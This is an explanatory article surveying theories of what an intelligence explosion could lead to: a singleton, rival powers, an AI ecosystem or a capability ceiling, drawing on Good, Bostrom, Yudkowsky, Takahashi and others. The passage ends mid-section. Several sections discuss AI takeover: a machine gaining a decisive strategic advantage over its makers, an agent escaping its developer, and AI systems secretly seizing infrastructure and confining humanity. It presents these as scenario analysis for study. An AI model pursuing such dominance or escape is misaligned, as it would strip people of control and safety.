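# Four outcomes of an intelligence explosion: a single dominant power, several rivals, an ecosystem of AIs, or a ceiling

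## The intelligence explosion and the four outcomes

An intelligence explosion is a rapid growth in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems designing better AI systems. The idea dates from the early 1960s. Most of the debate is about whether this process could begin and how fast it would run, and less of it is about what kind of world would result. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2018), a paper by the computational biologist Koichi Takahashi for the annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, describes four possible outcomes. One actor might come to dominate all the others, or several powers might hold one another back. A large population of AI systems might develop in which none can dominate. Machine capability might also reach a limit before any of this happens.

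### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that an explosion would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design every machine that came after them, but declined to guess on what principles. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell its makers how to control it. Many quotations leave out this condition, but Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* keeps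 it.

The passage skips steps that the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplied in *The Singularity*. He starts from a machine that is more intelligent than any human and so better at designing machines. It can design a machine more intelligent than any that humans can design. Humans designed the first machine, so it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to the new machine, and if each machine does what it is capable of, the result is a series of ever more intelligent machines.

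Chalmers then puts the argument as three premises. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will follow soon after AI, and that AI++ will follow soon after AI+. He reads "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades, so the conclusion allows for a rather slow explosion. Each premise includes the proviso "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems, whether a disaster such as a nuclear war, a lack of inclination, or active prevention.

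The reasoning about successive designers does not establish how much better each machine is than the last. Suppose the first step adds one unit of intelligence and every later step adds half as much as the step before. Each machine is more intelligent than its predecessor, and there is no last machine, yet the total gain never reaches two units. An explosion therefore requires that the steps not shrink too quickly. Chalmers adds this claim in his third premise, the move from AI+ to AI++.

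A second process, which Chalmers calls a speed explosion, could accompany the intelligence explosion. He quotes a 1996 version by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In that version, computing speed doubles after every two years of designers' work, and machines take over the designing. Once the machines run twice as fast, they do two years' work in one year, then in six months, then in three. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years. If each generation is also 10% more intelligent than the last, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within those four years. Known physics rules out infinite speed and intelligence, so Chalmers concludes only that both might rise to the limits of what is physically possible, and that human brains are unlikely to be close to those limits.

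None of this settles who would hold the resulting power. Good (1962) considered that question in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, three years before his better-known paper. He wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he supposed the machines would hold a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and decide to connect themselves into one. He also allowed for a "ceiling" to machine intelligence, which would leave people with machines that were "merely fantastically useful", though he thought the odds were against it. The single machine, the pair of rivals and the ceiling all appear within two pages. He guessed a date of 1978, which proved wrong.

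### Decisive strategic advantage

Most of the four outcomes differ in whether anyone can obtain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom first explicitly defined the phrase in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, adds that the advantage depends on its holder's situation. A technology that would have allowed someone to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry also cautions that domination can be much harder than destruction. An AI system that wiped out humanity and perished in the same attack would never have held a decisive strategic advantage.

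Takahashi's version of the concept is strict. For every sequence of moves that opponents could make, the holder must have a reply that preserves its position. In game theory, this is called a winning strategy. A chess grandmaster who beats a club player in ninety-nine games out of a hundred is far stronger, but doesn't meet this standard because the grandmaster can still lose.

Such an advantage might produce what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart.

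An actor with a decisive strategic advantage might decline to use it, and so never form a singleton. Bostrom also allows for singletons that nobody imposes, for example where a self-enforcing moral code spreads until everyone follows it, or where all advanced cultures come to share the same basic values. Takahashi's division covers the narrower case in which a singleton arises because the first superintelligence gets far enough ahead.

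### Takahashi's branch points

Takahashi was looking for branch points rather than making a forecast. A branch point is a condition whose presence or absence leads toward one outcome instead of another. The longer Japanese article appeared in 2018, and an English version followed in 2023.

In Takahashi's singleton outcome, the first and only superintelligence acquires a decisive strategic advantage. In the multipolar outcome, such an advantage is technically possible, but politics or the interaction between the intelligent agents prevents any single agent from gaining it. In the ecosystem outcome, which the 2018 abstract calls the "Ecological scenario", the advantage is technically out of reach. Many autonomous AI systems operate, depend on one another and on human society, and are for practical purposes unstoppable, so human institutions may be unable to switch them off even though no single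 agent dominates. In the ceiling outcome, which he calls the upper-bound scenario, human-designed machines and all their descendants remain below human level in ability.

Six constraints decide which of these the world reaches.

| Constraint | What it would limit |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Whether machines can act and pursue goals without human direction |
| Improving self-structure | Whether a machine can redesign its own workings |
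| Thermodynamic efficiency | How much computation a given amount of energy can yield |
| Updating physical infrastructure | Whether machines can renew the hardware on which they run |
| Relative advantage | Whether greater intelligence gives a decisive edge over opponents |
| Locality | How quickly a system can respond, given that no signal outruns light |

The first constraint is autonomy. Machines that always need human direction remain tools, and the outcome is a ceiling. Autonomous machines remain part of an ecosystem as long as they cannot redesign themselves, cannot get more computation from their energy supply, or cannot replace their own hardware. Relative advantage and locality then affect whether superior intelligence would lead to dominance. A singleton becomes technically possible only once these constraints no longer hold. The only obstacles left to the leader are then politics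 and the resistance of rivals, and if these hold it back, the outcome is multipolar.

Takahashi also considers what would happen without the thermodynamic constraint and the speed-of-light limit. Only the renewal of physical components and the question of relative advantage would then remain before the branch to a singleton. He thinks reversible computing might get around the thermodynamic limit, but he knows of no feasible engineering method for getting around the speed of light.

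Takahashi's scheme best fits superintelligence that arises in computers, which is mostly what he has in mind. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge listed this as one of four possible origins, along with computer networks, the fusion of humans with machines, and biotechnology. Takahashi thinks humans who enhanced themselves with machines or biology would stay within an ecosystem unless they also renewed their physical components and broke through the thermodynamic limit. A computer network that "awakened" would respond slowly because its parts lie far apart, and would end in either a ceiling or an ecosystem.

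The division into four outcomes also depends on known physics holding, at least roughly. Intelligence must be comparable between very different systems, as Chalmers also had to assume, because otherwise "below human level" and "ahead" have no definite meaning. There must also be separate agents to count. Good had already seen that counting them is not straightforward, because if machines communicate closely enough, whether there is one machine or several becomes a matter of definition.

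### Three levels of capability

One can compress the six constraints into three levels on a single scale. This is a reconstruction and not Takahashi's own notation. Let A be the capability that a machine needs in order to act autonomously, D the capability that an actor needs for a decisive strategic advantage, and C the highest capability that machines can attain. D is higher than A. Then:

- if C is below A, the result is a ceiling;
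- if C lies between A and D, the result is an ecosystem;
- if C is above D, the result is a singleton or a multipolar world, depending on whether anything prevents the leader from getting there.

Each constraint moves at least one of the levels. Obstacles to autonomy raise A. Limits on self-redesign, energy efficiency and new hardware lower C. Weak returns to being smarter than one's opponents raise D. Locality affects two of the levels, because it limits how large a single fast-reacting mind can grow and slows its actions at a distance.

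Level D is the awkward one because it depends on how strong rivals are. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a critique of the idea that states should race to build human-level AI, illustrates this with numbered capability levels. Dominance may depend on the size of the gap between an actor and its rivals. An actor at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but have no such power over rivals who are only slightly behind. Advocates of racing seem instead to imagine some level N at which AI gives its owner dominance over everyone with weaker AI, including those at level N − 1.

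Let F be the capability of the closest follower and suppose, as the simplest case, that dominance requires a lead of 15 levels, so that D = F + 15. Let C, the limit on capability, be 40. When the follower is at level 15, the leader needs to reach level 30, which is attainable, so a singleton is technically possible. When the follower is at level 26, the leader needs level 41, which no machine can reach. The physics and the limit on capability are the same in both cases, but the world has moved from the singleton-or-multipolar branch of the tree to the ecosystem branch because the follower kept up. In this example, a leader can dominate only while the follower is at level 25 or lower, so an actor that reaches level 40 after the follower has passed level 25 cannot dominate.

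The additive gap is only an illustration. The required lead might be a ratio, or it might shrink as capabilities grow, and nobody has measured it. But if D depends on rivals at all, a forecast of how capable the best machine will be is not enough to predict the outcome.

### Where the outcomes run into each other

The ceiling belongs on the list as the case in which no intelligence explosion happens, so strictly speaking it is not an outcome of one. If machines never reach human level, Chalmers's first premise is false, no machine takes over design work from people, and the process Good described does not start.

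A looser definition would let the limit fall somewhat above human level, so that an explosion starts and then dies out. But on the tree, such a world will usually count as an ecosystem, because C then lies above A and may well lie below D. Every outcome presumably has some limit, because energy and the speed of light are finite. The outcomes differ in where that limit falls, so predicting that AI will plateau, without saying where, doesn't establish which outcome to expect.

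A smaller mismatch is that Takahashi places his limit at human level, whereas A marks the capability needed for autonomy. These levels can differ, since animals act autonomously with much less than human intelligence. A world full of autonomous machines that remained less intelligent than people would be a ceiling by Takahashi's definition but an ecosystem by the three-level version.

The line between the multipolar and ecosystem outcomes is even less clear. Takahashi grants that the multipolar outcome can be seen as an ecosystem of superintelligences. From the inside the two might look alike, with many powerful systems and none in charge. But no actor in an ecosystem could dominate however hard it tried, whereas in a multipolar world some actor could if a treaty or deterrent didn't stop it. The multipolar arrangement therefore lasts only as long as that treaty or deterrent, and this difference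 in stability is a good reason to keep the two outcomes separate.

It is hard to apply because D changes. If a follower stays close by stealing the leader's models, one could say either that dominance is technically impossible because the gap is too small, or that a hostile act has prevented it. A workable convention is to count the ordinary spread of technology among the conditions that determine D, and to count treaties, threats and sabotage as prevention, though theft does not fit clearly into either category.

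The multipolar outcome can also become a singleton. If rivals bind themselves to a treaty and give a common body the power to enforce it against all of them, they have created something close to Bostrom's single agency at the highest level. He stresses that a singleton could contain a wide variety of independent agents with their own goals.

### What a division by power leaves out

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible futures differently, into five scenarios written for the think tank Centre for Future Generations to help policymakers decide under uncertainty. The scenarios differ in how fast AI progresses and how concentrated the development of the most advanced systems is. In "Plateau", AI runs into technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications. In "Big AI", a handful of American companies dominate with agents that still need human oversight.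 In "Diplomacy", governments agree on controls after an AI agent escapes from its developer. In "Arms race", the United States and China compete against each other. In "Take-off", AI systems take over their own development.

Plateau is close to a ceiling, but several of the other scenarios don't fit the four outcomes well. In one ending of Big AI, five firms control so much of the digital economy that when some of them hint at leaving the European Union, the threat could cripple its competitiveness overnight. Their agents cannot yet come up with promising scientific hypotheses, and no firm has anything like a decisive strategic advantage. In the tree, this world would count as a ceiling or an ecosystem, but neither label captures the firms' power, which is the most important fact about it. In one ending of Arms race, the two powers strike each other's data centres under the threat of nuclear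 escalation, and a war in progress is hard to place in any of the four outcomes. The other ending, in which three blocs inspect one another and maintain a fragile multipolar balance, fits the "several rivals" outcome well.

The largest gap appears in the Take-off scenario. In its "Loss of control" ending, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes advanced AI systems with clashing goals that secretly gain control of the world's infrastructure. They avoid open conflict because they fear mutual destruction, and eventually agree to build a single successor that will replace them all and pursue a weighted compromise between their goals. The agreement resembles Good's satellite summit, but the result is grim. The surviving humans live in comfortable enclaves that they may not leave, and by 2196 only 220 million remain. Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers both this world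 and a democratic world republic.

Dividing the outcomes by power alone leaves out whether people remain in control. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes three views among experts. The "dominance" doctrine holds that the first actor to build superintelligence will overpower everyone else. The "extinction" doctrine holds that humanity will lose control of superintelligence and probably die out or be permanently disempowered. The third, "replacement", expects AI to take over much human work without overturning the existing order. The dominance and extinction camps largely agree about how fast and how far AI will develop, but they disagree about whether a superintelligence's operators could keep it under their command. Both can consistently expect a single dominant power, so this division groups them together.

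## The case for a single dominant power

### The singleton hypothesis

The expectation of a single dominant power predates today's AI systems and does not depend on them. In the 2005 essay that defined the singleton, Bostrom proposed the singleton hypothesis, which holds that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form one. He considered the question open but thought the hypothesis more likely true than not. He gave no date and did not predict what kind of singleton would form.

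The definition requires only secure supremacy and effective control, so it covers far more than a world republic or a dictatorship. A superintelligent machine might meet it while enforcing only a few background conditions, such as security, and remain almost undetectable in daily life. A moral code could meet it without any ruler. If the code tells its followers to favor one another, and enough people follow it and can check that others do too, outsiders gain by joining and the code may spread to everyone. Values that everyone has come to share count because Bostrom treats the values, together with everyone who holds them, as an agency in a broad sense. All these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, in which each party's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. A world government would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within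 reach of Earth.

Bostrom starts with a historical trend towards larger political units. Hunter-gatherer bands gave way to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and more recently multinational organisations and regional alliances have appeared. If the trend continues, it ends in a single unit. The most recent steps support this extrapolation least, because they have improved coordination without creating anything that could suppress a rival. The United Nations, for example, cannot coerce its strongest members the way a nation state can usually coerce its provinces.

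Better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control and AI would make it easier for one agency to govern everyone, although wider use of cryptography could make central control harder. A breakthrough in AI or in molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing at the scale of molecules) could also give one agency a decisive lead, which it could use to stop others from catching up. Public demand for a singleton, or single governing agency, might also grow if people came to think that nothing else could solve the worst coordination problems. A catastrophe could speed this up, as the two world wars sped up the creation of the League of Nations and the United Nations. A singleton with good enough security technology might last forever.

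The historical trend and the demand for coordination favour a singleton built largely by consent, perhaps over centuries, while a technological lead favours one that the leader imposes quickly. Only the second kind matches Takahashi's singleton outcome, so Bostrom's "more likely true than not" is not an estimate of how likely that outcome is.

### From takeoff to dominance

In *Superintelligence*, nine years after the essay, Bostrom worked out how AI could lead to a single dominant power. The same reasoning now underlies much of the argument about who should build advanced AI first. *The free world must prevail*, part of the essay series Situational Awareness, asserts that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". A critical essay, *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), describes the belief that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, or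 AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks) can lock in the advantage forever, unless the machine turns out to be misaligned and kills everybody. It traces both the talk of an AI race and the original case for investing in AI companies to this belief.

Bostrom begins by comparing the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from human level to strongly superhuman, with the gap between the leading project and the next. For six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, he estimates that the second superpower followed the first by between one month, for human spaceflight, and 60 months, for missiles with several independently targeted warheads. The Soviet Union got the atomic bomb 49 months after the United States. If gaps between AI projects are similar, a takeoff lasting hours, days or weeks would almost certainly finish in one project before it started in another,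 while one lasting decades would probably involve several projects at once.

In a takeoff of intermediate length, the result also depends on how the time is divided before and after the "crossover", the point at which the system contributes more to its own improvement than all outside effort does. Bostrom imagines a one-year takeoff with a leader six months ahead, in which a system reaches the crossover after nine months and strong superintelligence three months later. When the leader finishes, the follower is six months into its own takeoff and three months short of the crossover. The leader can then disable the follower's project. If the crossover instead came after three months and superintelligence nine months later, the follower would already be three months past the crossover when the leader finished, and would be much harder to stop.

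Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would be overwhelmingly good at six things: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research, economic production and improving its own intelligence. He concludes that whoever controlled the first superintelligence would probably have a decisive strategic advantage, and that the machine itself might have one over its makers. This conclusion depends on the assumption that such skills are enough to defeat opponents who hold most of the world's weapons and factories.

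The holder must also choose to use the advantage. The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and may have been able to dominate. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann were among those who advocated threatening or launching a first strike, but the government did neither.

Bostrom thinks much of what keeps people from seizing power might not restrain an AI system. Few people would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI system could value each additional unit of resources as much as the last. People also refuse some acts whatever the gain, and they cannot foresee what will follow a seizure of power. Conspirators also have reason to fear one another. If sixty members of a group of a hundred can take power from the rest, thirty-five of the sixty can later do the same to the other twenty-five. A single AI system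 would not face this problem. The expense and harm of seizing power are a further restraint, but they shrink as the advantage grows. A state that could disarm every other country without killing anyone would find a first strike much more tempting.

This account of motive fits a machine that has escaped human control better than it fits a government or company whose AI obeys it. Human leaders would still have scruples and an aversion to risk, but a small group with obedient AI systems would need fewer soldiers and officials to go along with its plans.

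### Yudkowsky's argument from self-improvement

Knowledge helps people produce more knowledge, which could let the country that knows most pull further and further ahead. Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that this has not happened because knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could easily import what others had already discovered. By contrast, the ancestors of humans did leave chimpanzees far behind, because their genetic improvements could not spread to chimpanzees.

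An AI project could resemble either case. In the scenario that leads to a singleton, the few leading projects keep their research secret, and their systems are too different to exchange improvements. One project finds a better algorithm, and its system begins to improve itself, with the largest gains near the end. A rival that was only seven days behind is then far less advanced, and the leader can shut it down or restrict its growth. In the opposite scenario, many similar systems trade improvements, no project can grow explosively by itself, and those that fall behind catch up with little effort.

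Yudkowsky argues that high enough returns from self-improvement would produce a singleton "almost regardless of other variables". He illustrates this with a deliberately implausible trick that yields superintelligence five seconds after its discovery. A second project is very unlikely to find the trick within the same five seconds, however many projects there are. The discoverer would also have little reason to sell it, since keeping it secret for five seconds would be worth more than any price. The one exception he allows is that very large minds might inevitably split into quarrelling parts.

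The argument holds if the takeoff lasts five seconds, and probably if it lasts a few days, but it weakens steadily as the takeoff gets longer. Yudkowsky expected a single system to pull ahead mainly because he expected the returns to be large. He gave less weight to the fact that AI designs at the time were incompatible, and he took seriously the economist Robin Hanson's argument that successful methods would eliminate this variety.

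### Dominance without a fast takeoff

Many critics of this picture expect AI to transform the world as the Industrial Revolution did, through continuous growth spread across many companies and countries. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) granted this and argued that one project might still dominate. He used the AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

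Kokotajlo then compared military power across time. He judged that Germany in 1939 would very probably have beaten the entire world of 1910, and that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. A state 30 years ahead of all others could therefore have conquered the world at several points in the last three centuries. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is between about four months and three years, which a well-funded technology project can have. England failed to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but Kokotajlo thought that an AI company could keep secrets better than a whole economy. He put the chance that some project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a world at 30% or more.

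Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had wrongly assumed a leader could keep its lead, when a lead measured in years shrinks automatically as everyone speeds up. He still believed that a lead of four months to three years would be enough for a decisive strategic advantage, and that such leads are fairly common. He also thought that a company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain that advantage. Christiano agreed that a major country might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but he did not think a company could. The surviving claim is that a gradual takeoff does not rule out a singleton.

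A leader might also become dominant without attacking anyone. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers an economy whose growth rate rises with its size because AI turns output into more labour. If two blocs begin with 60% and 40% of world output, and each bloc's growth rate is proportional to its own output, the smaller will have grown only two and a half times by the time the larger has grown tenfold. The larger will then produce 86% of the total, and 98% once it has grown a hundredfold. If both blocs grew exponentially at the same rate, the split would stay at 60 to 40.

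Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest, because countries that trade with each other grow as one economy. Three-quarters of the world trading together would outgrow a country with one quarter. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output, which the United States and its allies together already have. It must also keep others from copying its technology. Forethought considers this the most serious obstacle and notes that the developers of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 copied and improved on American training methods. It tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. Companies would have to give up foreign sales and the country would have to accept lower output for a time, which few governments could impose without a strong ideological motive or a coup.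 RAND, an American think tank, leaves open whether an early lead in AGI would become permanent or erode as rivals invest and imitate.

### The asymmetry argument

Another argument for expecting a singleton is based on stability and does not depend on any single race. *Paths to singleton*, an essay that sorts theories of AI takeoff by their assumptions, says, "Multipolar situations can become singletons, but singletons are always stable." An established singleton would have the motive and the means to prevent any similarly powerful agent from arising. A world of several powers has no comparable way to make itself permanent, so one of them could still win.

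A multipolar world could end in several ways, even after superintelligence arrives. Bostrom's 2014 book describes a second technological leap. Two projects might complete the first takeoff a few days apart, with neither able to dominate. If machines then do research thousands of times faster than people, those few days could be enough for the leader to make another breakthrough, provided its rival could not copy the work equally fast. Large organisations might also become easier to run. Companies and states now lose efficiency as they grow, partly because their members have their own interests, but an organisation staffed by loyal copies of one digital mind could grow without this loss. The powers could also unite by treaty.

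If a singleton never ends, even a small annual chance of one forming makes a singleton almost certain given enough time. Suppose a multipolar world has a probability p of becoming a singleton in any given year. The probability that a singleton has formed after n years is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, this is 63% after a century and more than 99.99% after a thousand years.

But the chance could fall over time. If it is 10% in the first decade and halves in every decade after that, the probability that a singleton ever forms is only about 19%. The chance might well fall like this if defence became much easier than attack. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) allows for a lasting advantage of defence that would sustain a perpetual balance of power, and for treaties that AI systems enforce indefinitely. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* extends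 the idea to space. If star systems are easy to defend, their first owners could in principle keep them forever, so a multipolar world could be as permanent as a singleton.

It may also be wrong to assume that a singleton would never end, though there are reasons to think one based on AI would last longer than any past empire. Past empires changed when rulers died, successors held different values, or outsiders intervened. Forethought describes how a dominant power could remove these sources of change. It would train an AI system to uphold a constitution, give it control of the police and army, and store copies in many places. It would periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted. The first version would need to have the intended goals, because any mistake in them would be preserved too.

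Suppose instead that singletons do collapse. If one forms with probability p in each year without one, and collapses with probability q in each year with one, then in the long run the world spends p/(p + q) of its time under a singleton. With p at 1% and q at 0.1%, that is 91% of the time, but if both are 1%, it is only half. The asymmetry argument gives good reason to think that q would be low, and therefore that a singleton would last, but it can't be used to estimate p. *Paths to singleton* includes the possibility that a singleton is infeasible or would require too many resources, in which case p is zero and the asymmetry makes no difference. The argument therefore makes a singleton likely only if there is independent evidence that one can form and that the opportunity will keep recurring.

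### Where the steps can fail

In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) objects that each step from a lead to dominance can fail. The takeoff may be slow enough for rivals to make their own breakthroughs. The leader may be unable to disable a competitor it has not discovered. Keeping its methods secret does not help against rivals who find other methods. Ruling the world also may not be useful to a system with many goals.

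Wu argues that it takes time to turn a discovery into power. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb did not explode until July 1945, and even then the United States did not gain control of the world. Rivals can use that time to prepare, and they need only enough strength to resist, which usually takes less time to build than dominance. A rival can therefore be well behind and still be ready in time.

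The objection is stronger if the steps to dominance are independent. Five steps with an 80% chance each would then all succeed only about a third of the time. But the steps are not independent, because several of them depend on how long the takeoff lasts. If it lasts a few days, rivals will probably not have started their own, will not have time to copy the leader, and will not have countermeasures ready. If it lasts twenty years, the leader will probably fail on all three counts. The chance of dominance is therefore closer to the chance of a very fast takeoff than to the product of the five probabilities.

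Paul Christiano made much the same distinction in the comments on Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. He agreed that a very fast change in capability would give a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. For slower changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He noted that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times as productive would still produce only a modest fraction of world output.

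Defenders of the singleton can also reply that if one leader falls short, another may succeed after the next breakthrough, and that by the asymmetry argument these repeated chances add up. Wu answers this only in part, by arguing that rivals could counter later breakthroughs too. The dissertation concludes only that nobody should neglect the possibility of competition between several AI systems, which few who expect a singleton would need to deny. Still, the objection shows that being first does not automatically lead to dominance, though many advocates of an AI race present it that way.

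### Living under a singleton

Bostrom thinks a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and the benefits he lists all come from solving coordination problems. A singleton could prevent arms races, which are expensive even when they do not end in war. It could stop a race to colonise space in which, according to a model by Robin Hanson, the competitors would use up much of what they were competing for. It could also prevent evolution from favouring ways of life that nobody would want, by changing which traits help their bearers survive and reproduce.

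Bostrom also expects a singleton to avert extreme inequality, which could arise if a state or small group used superintelligence to harm everyone else or take most of the world's resources. This benefit depends on the singleton existing before the technological breakthrough. A group that used the breakthrough to seize power could also form a singleton, but this is the outcome the earlier singleton was supposed to prevent. The AI route described in this section leads to the later kind, so it wouldn't necessarily bring the benefits of a world government formed by agreement.

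The main danger is that if the singleton turns out badly, a whole civilisation goes wrong at once. When a single state adopts a ruinous economic system today, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it or intervene, and reformers can learn from better-run societies. None of these remedies would exist under a bad singleton. A good one might preserve a variety of societies within itself to reduce the risk. Bostrom also lists extra layers of bureaucracy as a drawback, though this would depend on how the singleton governed.

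Wu raises the same worry about AI in particular. An AI system told to make people happy might decide to drug them, and if it ruled alone, nothing could undo the mistake. If several systems shared power, the others might punish one that broke the rules, or at least limit its reach. Wu concludes that competition would be safer for humanity. That conclusion depends on at least some of the competing systems having a reason to protect people, and Wu gives little weight to the harm people might suffer if the systems fought.

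Trying to create a singleton carries its own risks. Bostrom warns that using force against powerful opponents could be damaging, and so could trying to prevent a singleton. Zweibelson (2023), who directs a strategy group at the United States Space Command, calls the military version of this problem the "singleton paradox". An AI singleton might end war, or it might start a catastrophic war between those who have one and those still trying to build one.

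## The case for lasting rivalry between several powers

A lead produces a singleton only if its holder can turn it into dominance before others catch up. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge leans towards thinking nobody will manage this, though he calls confident predictions foolhardy. He calls the expectation of a singleton "AI monotheism". He uses "AI polytheism" for a long period, or a fairly stable balance, in which many AI systems have roughly equal power. There might be only a handful of them, or enough to form a market economy.

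His arguments about slow hardware and diminishing returns support Takahashi's ecosystem outcome, and his argument about coalitions against a leader supports the multipolar one.

### Why a leader may not pull away

A small lead becomes decisive only if the leader's capability doubles in much less time than the follower's lag. If both double their capability every year and the leader is six months ahead, the leader stays about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If both double every week, the same six-month lead makes the leader about 67 million times as capable.

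Yudkowsky assumed in his scenarios that doublings would take seconds or hours. Millidge traces this assumption to the idea that a machine would think at about the clock speed of a processor, or billions of steps a second. Today's AI systems produce at most a few thousand tokens (words or parts of words) a second, and training a successor commonly takes three to six months, so a six-month lead amounts to one or two generations. Obtaining more chips and electricity also takes months or years, however capable the AI system is.

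The example of steady doubling assumes that a system twice as capable improves itself twice as fast. Millidge suspects that the returns are lower. Developers have to double their training resources each time they want the same further reduction in a model's errors. Algorithms seem to improve by a roughly constant percentage each year, even though the field is growing rapidly. With such returns, the leader's relative advantage shrinks. If capability grows with the square of time, for instance, a leader with a six-month head start is four times as capable as the follower one year after the leader began, but only 1.23 times as capable after five. The absolute gap still widens, so lower returns protect the follower only if dominance depends on the ratio between their capabilities.

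Millidge calls the evidence circumstantial and says the long exponential growth in computing power may be an exception. The evidence also comes from companies that train each new model over several months. A system that could learn new skills while running, or rewrite the software around its neural network, might improve without waiting for the next training run.

A leader would also need time to use its superiority. Elections are years apart, and cornering the market for chips or staff would probably take longer than a lead of a few months. A cyberattack would be faster. An intruder could delete a rival's models or plant errors that slowly ruin them. Millidge thinks defence generally has the advantage in computer security, but suspects a superintelligence would be very good at attack.

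In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a simple model of this. A single power emerges if the leader can prepare an attack before the follower catches up and prepares a defence. If the follower lags by about 15 days and needs 3 to prepare a defence, while an attack takes about 30, the chance of a single power is roughly 0.3%, assuming modest uncertainty about each figure. If the lag is 60 days and an attack takes 6, a single power is almost certain. They lean towards the second kind of case, partly because an attacker with few resources needs to find only one weakness that the defender has missed.

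The length of the takeoff makes no difference in their model, because leader and follower both have to go through it. But this result depends on the assumption that the follower has no defence until it completes its own takeoff. If partial progress brings partial protection, a slow takeoff helps the follower, as Bostrom's reasoning suggests.

### Coalitions against the leader

A leader that cannot defeat its rivals outright might still outgrow them, like the larger bloc in Forethought's example. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the text of his December 2025 keynote, Millidge compares this to strategy games such as Civilization, in which a strong player keeps extending its lead over computer-run opponents until it wins. Human opponents see this coming and join forces. A leader with a strength of 30 can beat any one of four rivals with a strength of 20 each, but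 not all four together. Millidge describes this as the gap between "more powerful than anybody" and "more powerful than everybody". He thinks such coalitions were the main obstacle to any European state's dominance in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries.

The rivals have to combine while they are still stronger together than the leader. If economic output is a fair measure of strength, the United States and its allies together are already at least as strong as their combined rivals. There must also be several rivals of similar strength. The think tank Chatham House argued in 2026 that current trends may make it harder for one or two actors to dominate the AI industry. Games probably exaggerate how well coalitions work, as Millidge admits, because players can talk instantly and care about little except winning.

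Even a successful balance might not last, because the rivals could merge. A power staffed by copies of one mind would avoid the internal conflicts that limit large states. Other systems might then gain more by joining this "super-mind" than by competing with it, and Millidge accepts that everything might converge on a singleton. By contrast, Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) argues that no mind or state can be fully unified, so a stable singleton is doubtful even on one planet. That argument generalises from minds and states whose parts nobody could copy or inspect, so it may not apply to software.

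Expansion into space could also end the balance if settled star systems are easy to defend. A power that controlled most of the Sun's energy might stop its rivals from launching colony ships, and so acquire nearly all of the reachable universe while they survived on Earth. Millidge estimates that it would have to block their launches for thousands or even millions of years.

### An economy of copied workers

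The economist Robin Hanson gives the most detailed account of life in such a world. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he imagines that people learn to copy a human brain into a computer before they can write an equally capable program from scratch. His reasoning applies to any worker that exists as software, and Bostrom extends it to AI in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*.

Hanson's example is an uploaded contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees if the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. The copy can borrow money for its hardware and repay the loan from its wages. As long as lawyers earn more than her minimum, further copies are worth making, and the added competition lowers wages for contract law to the least that any such lawyer will accept. A large share of all contract lawyers may end up being copies of one person.

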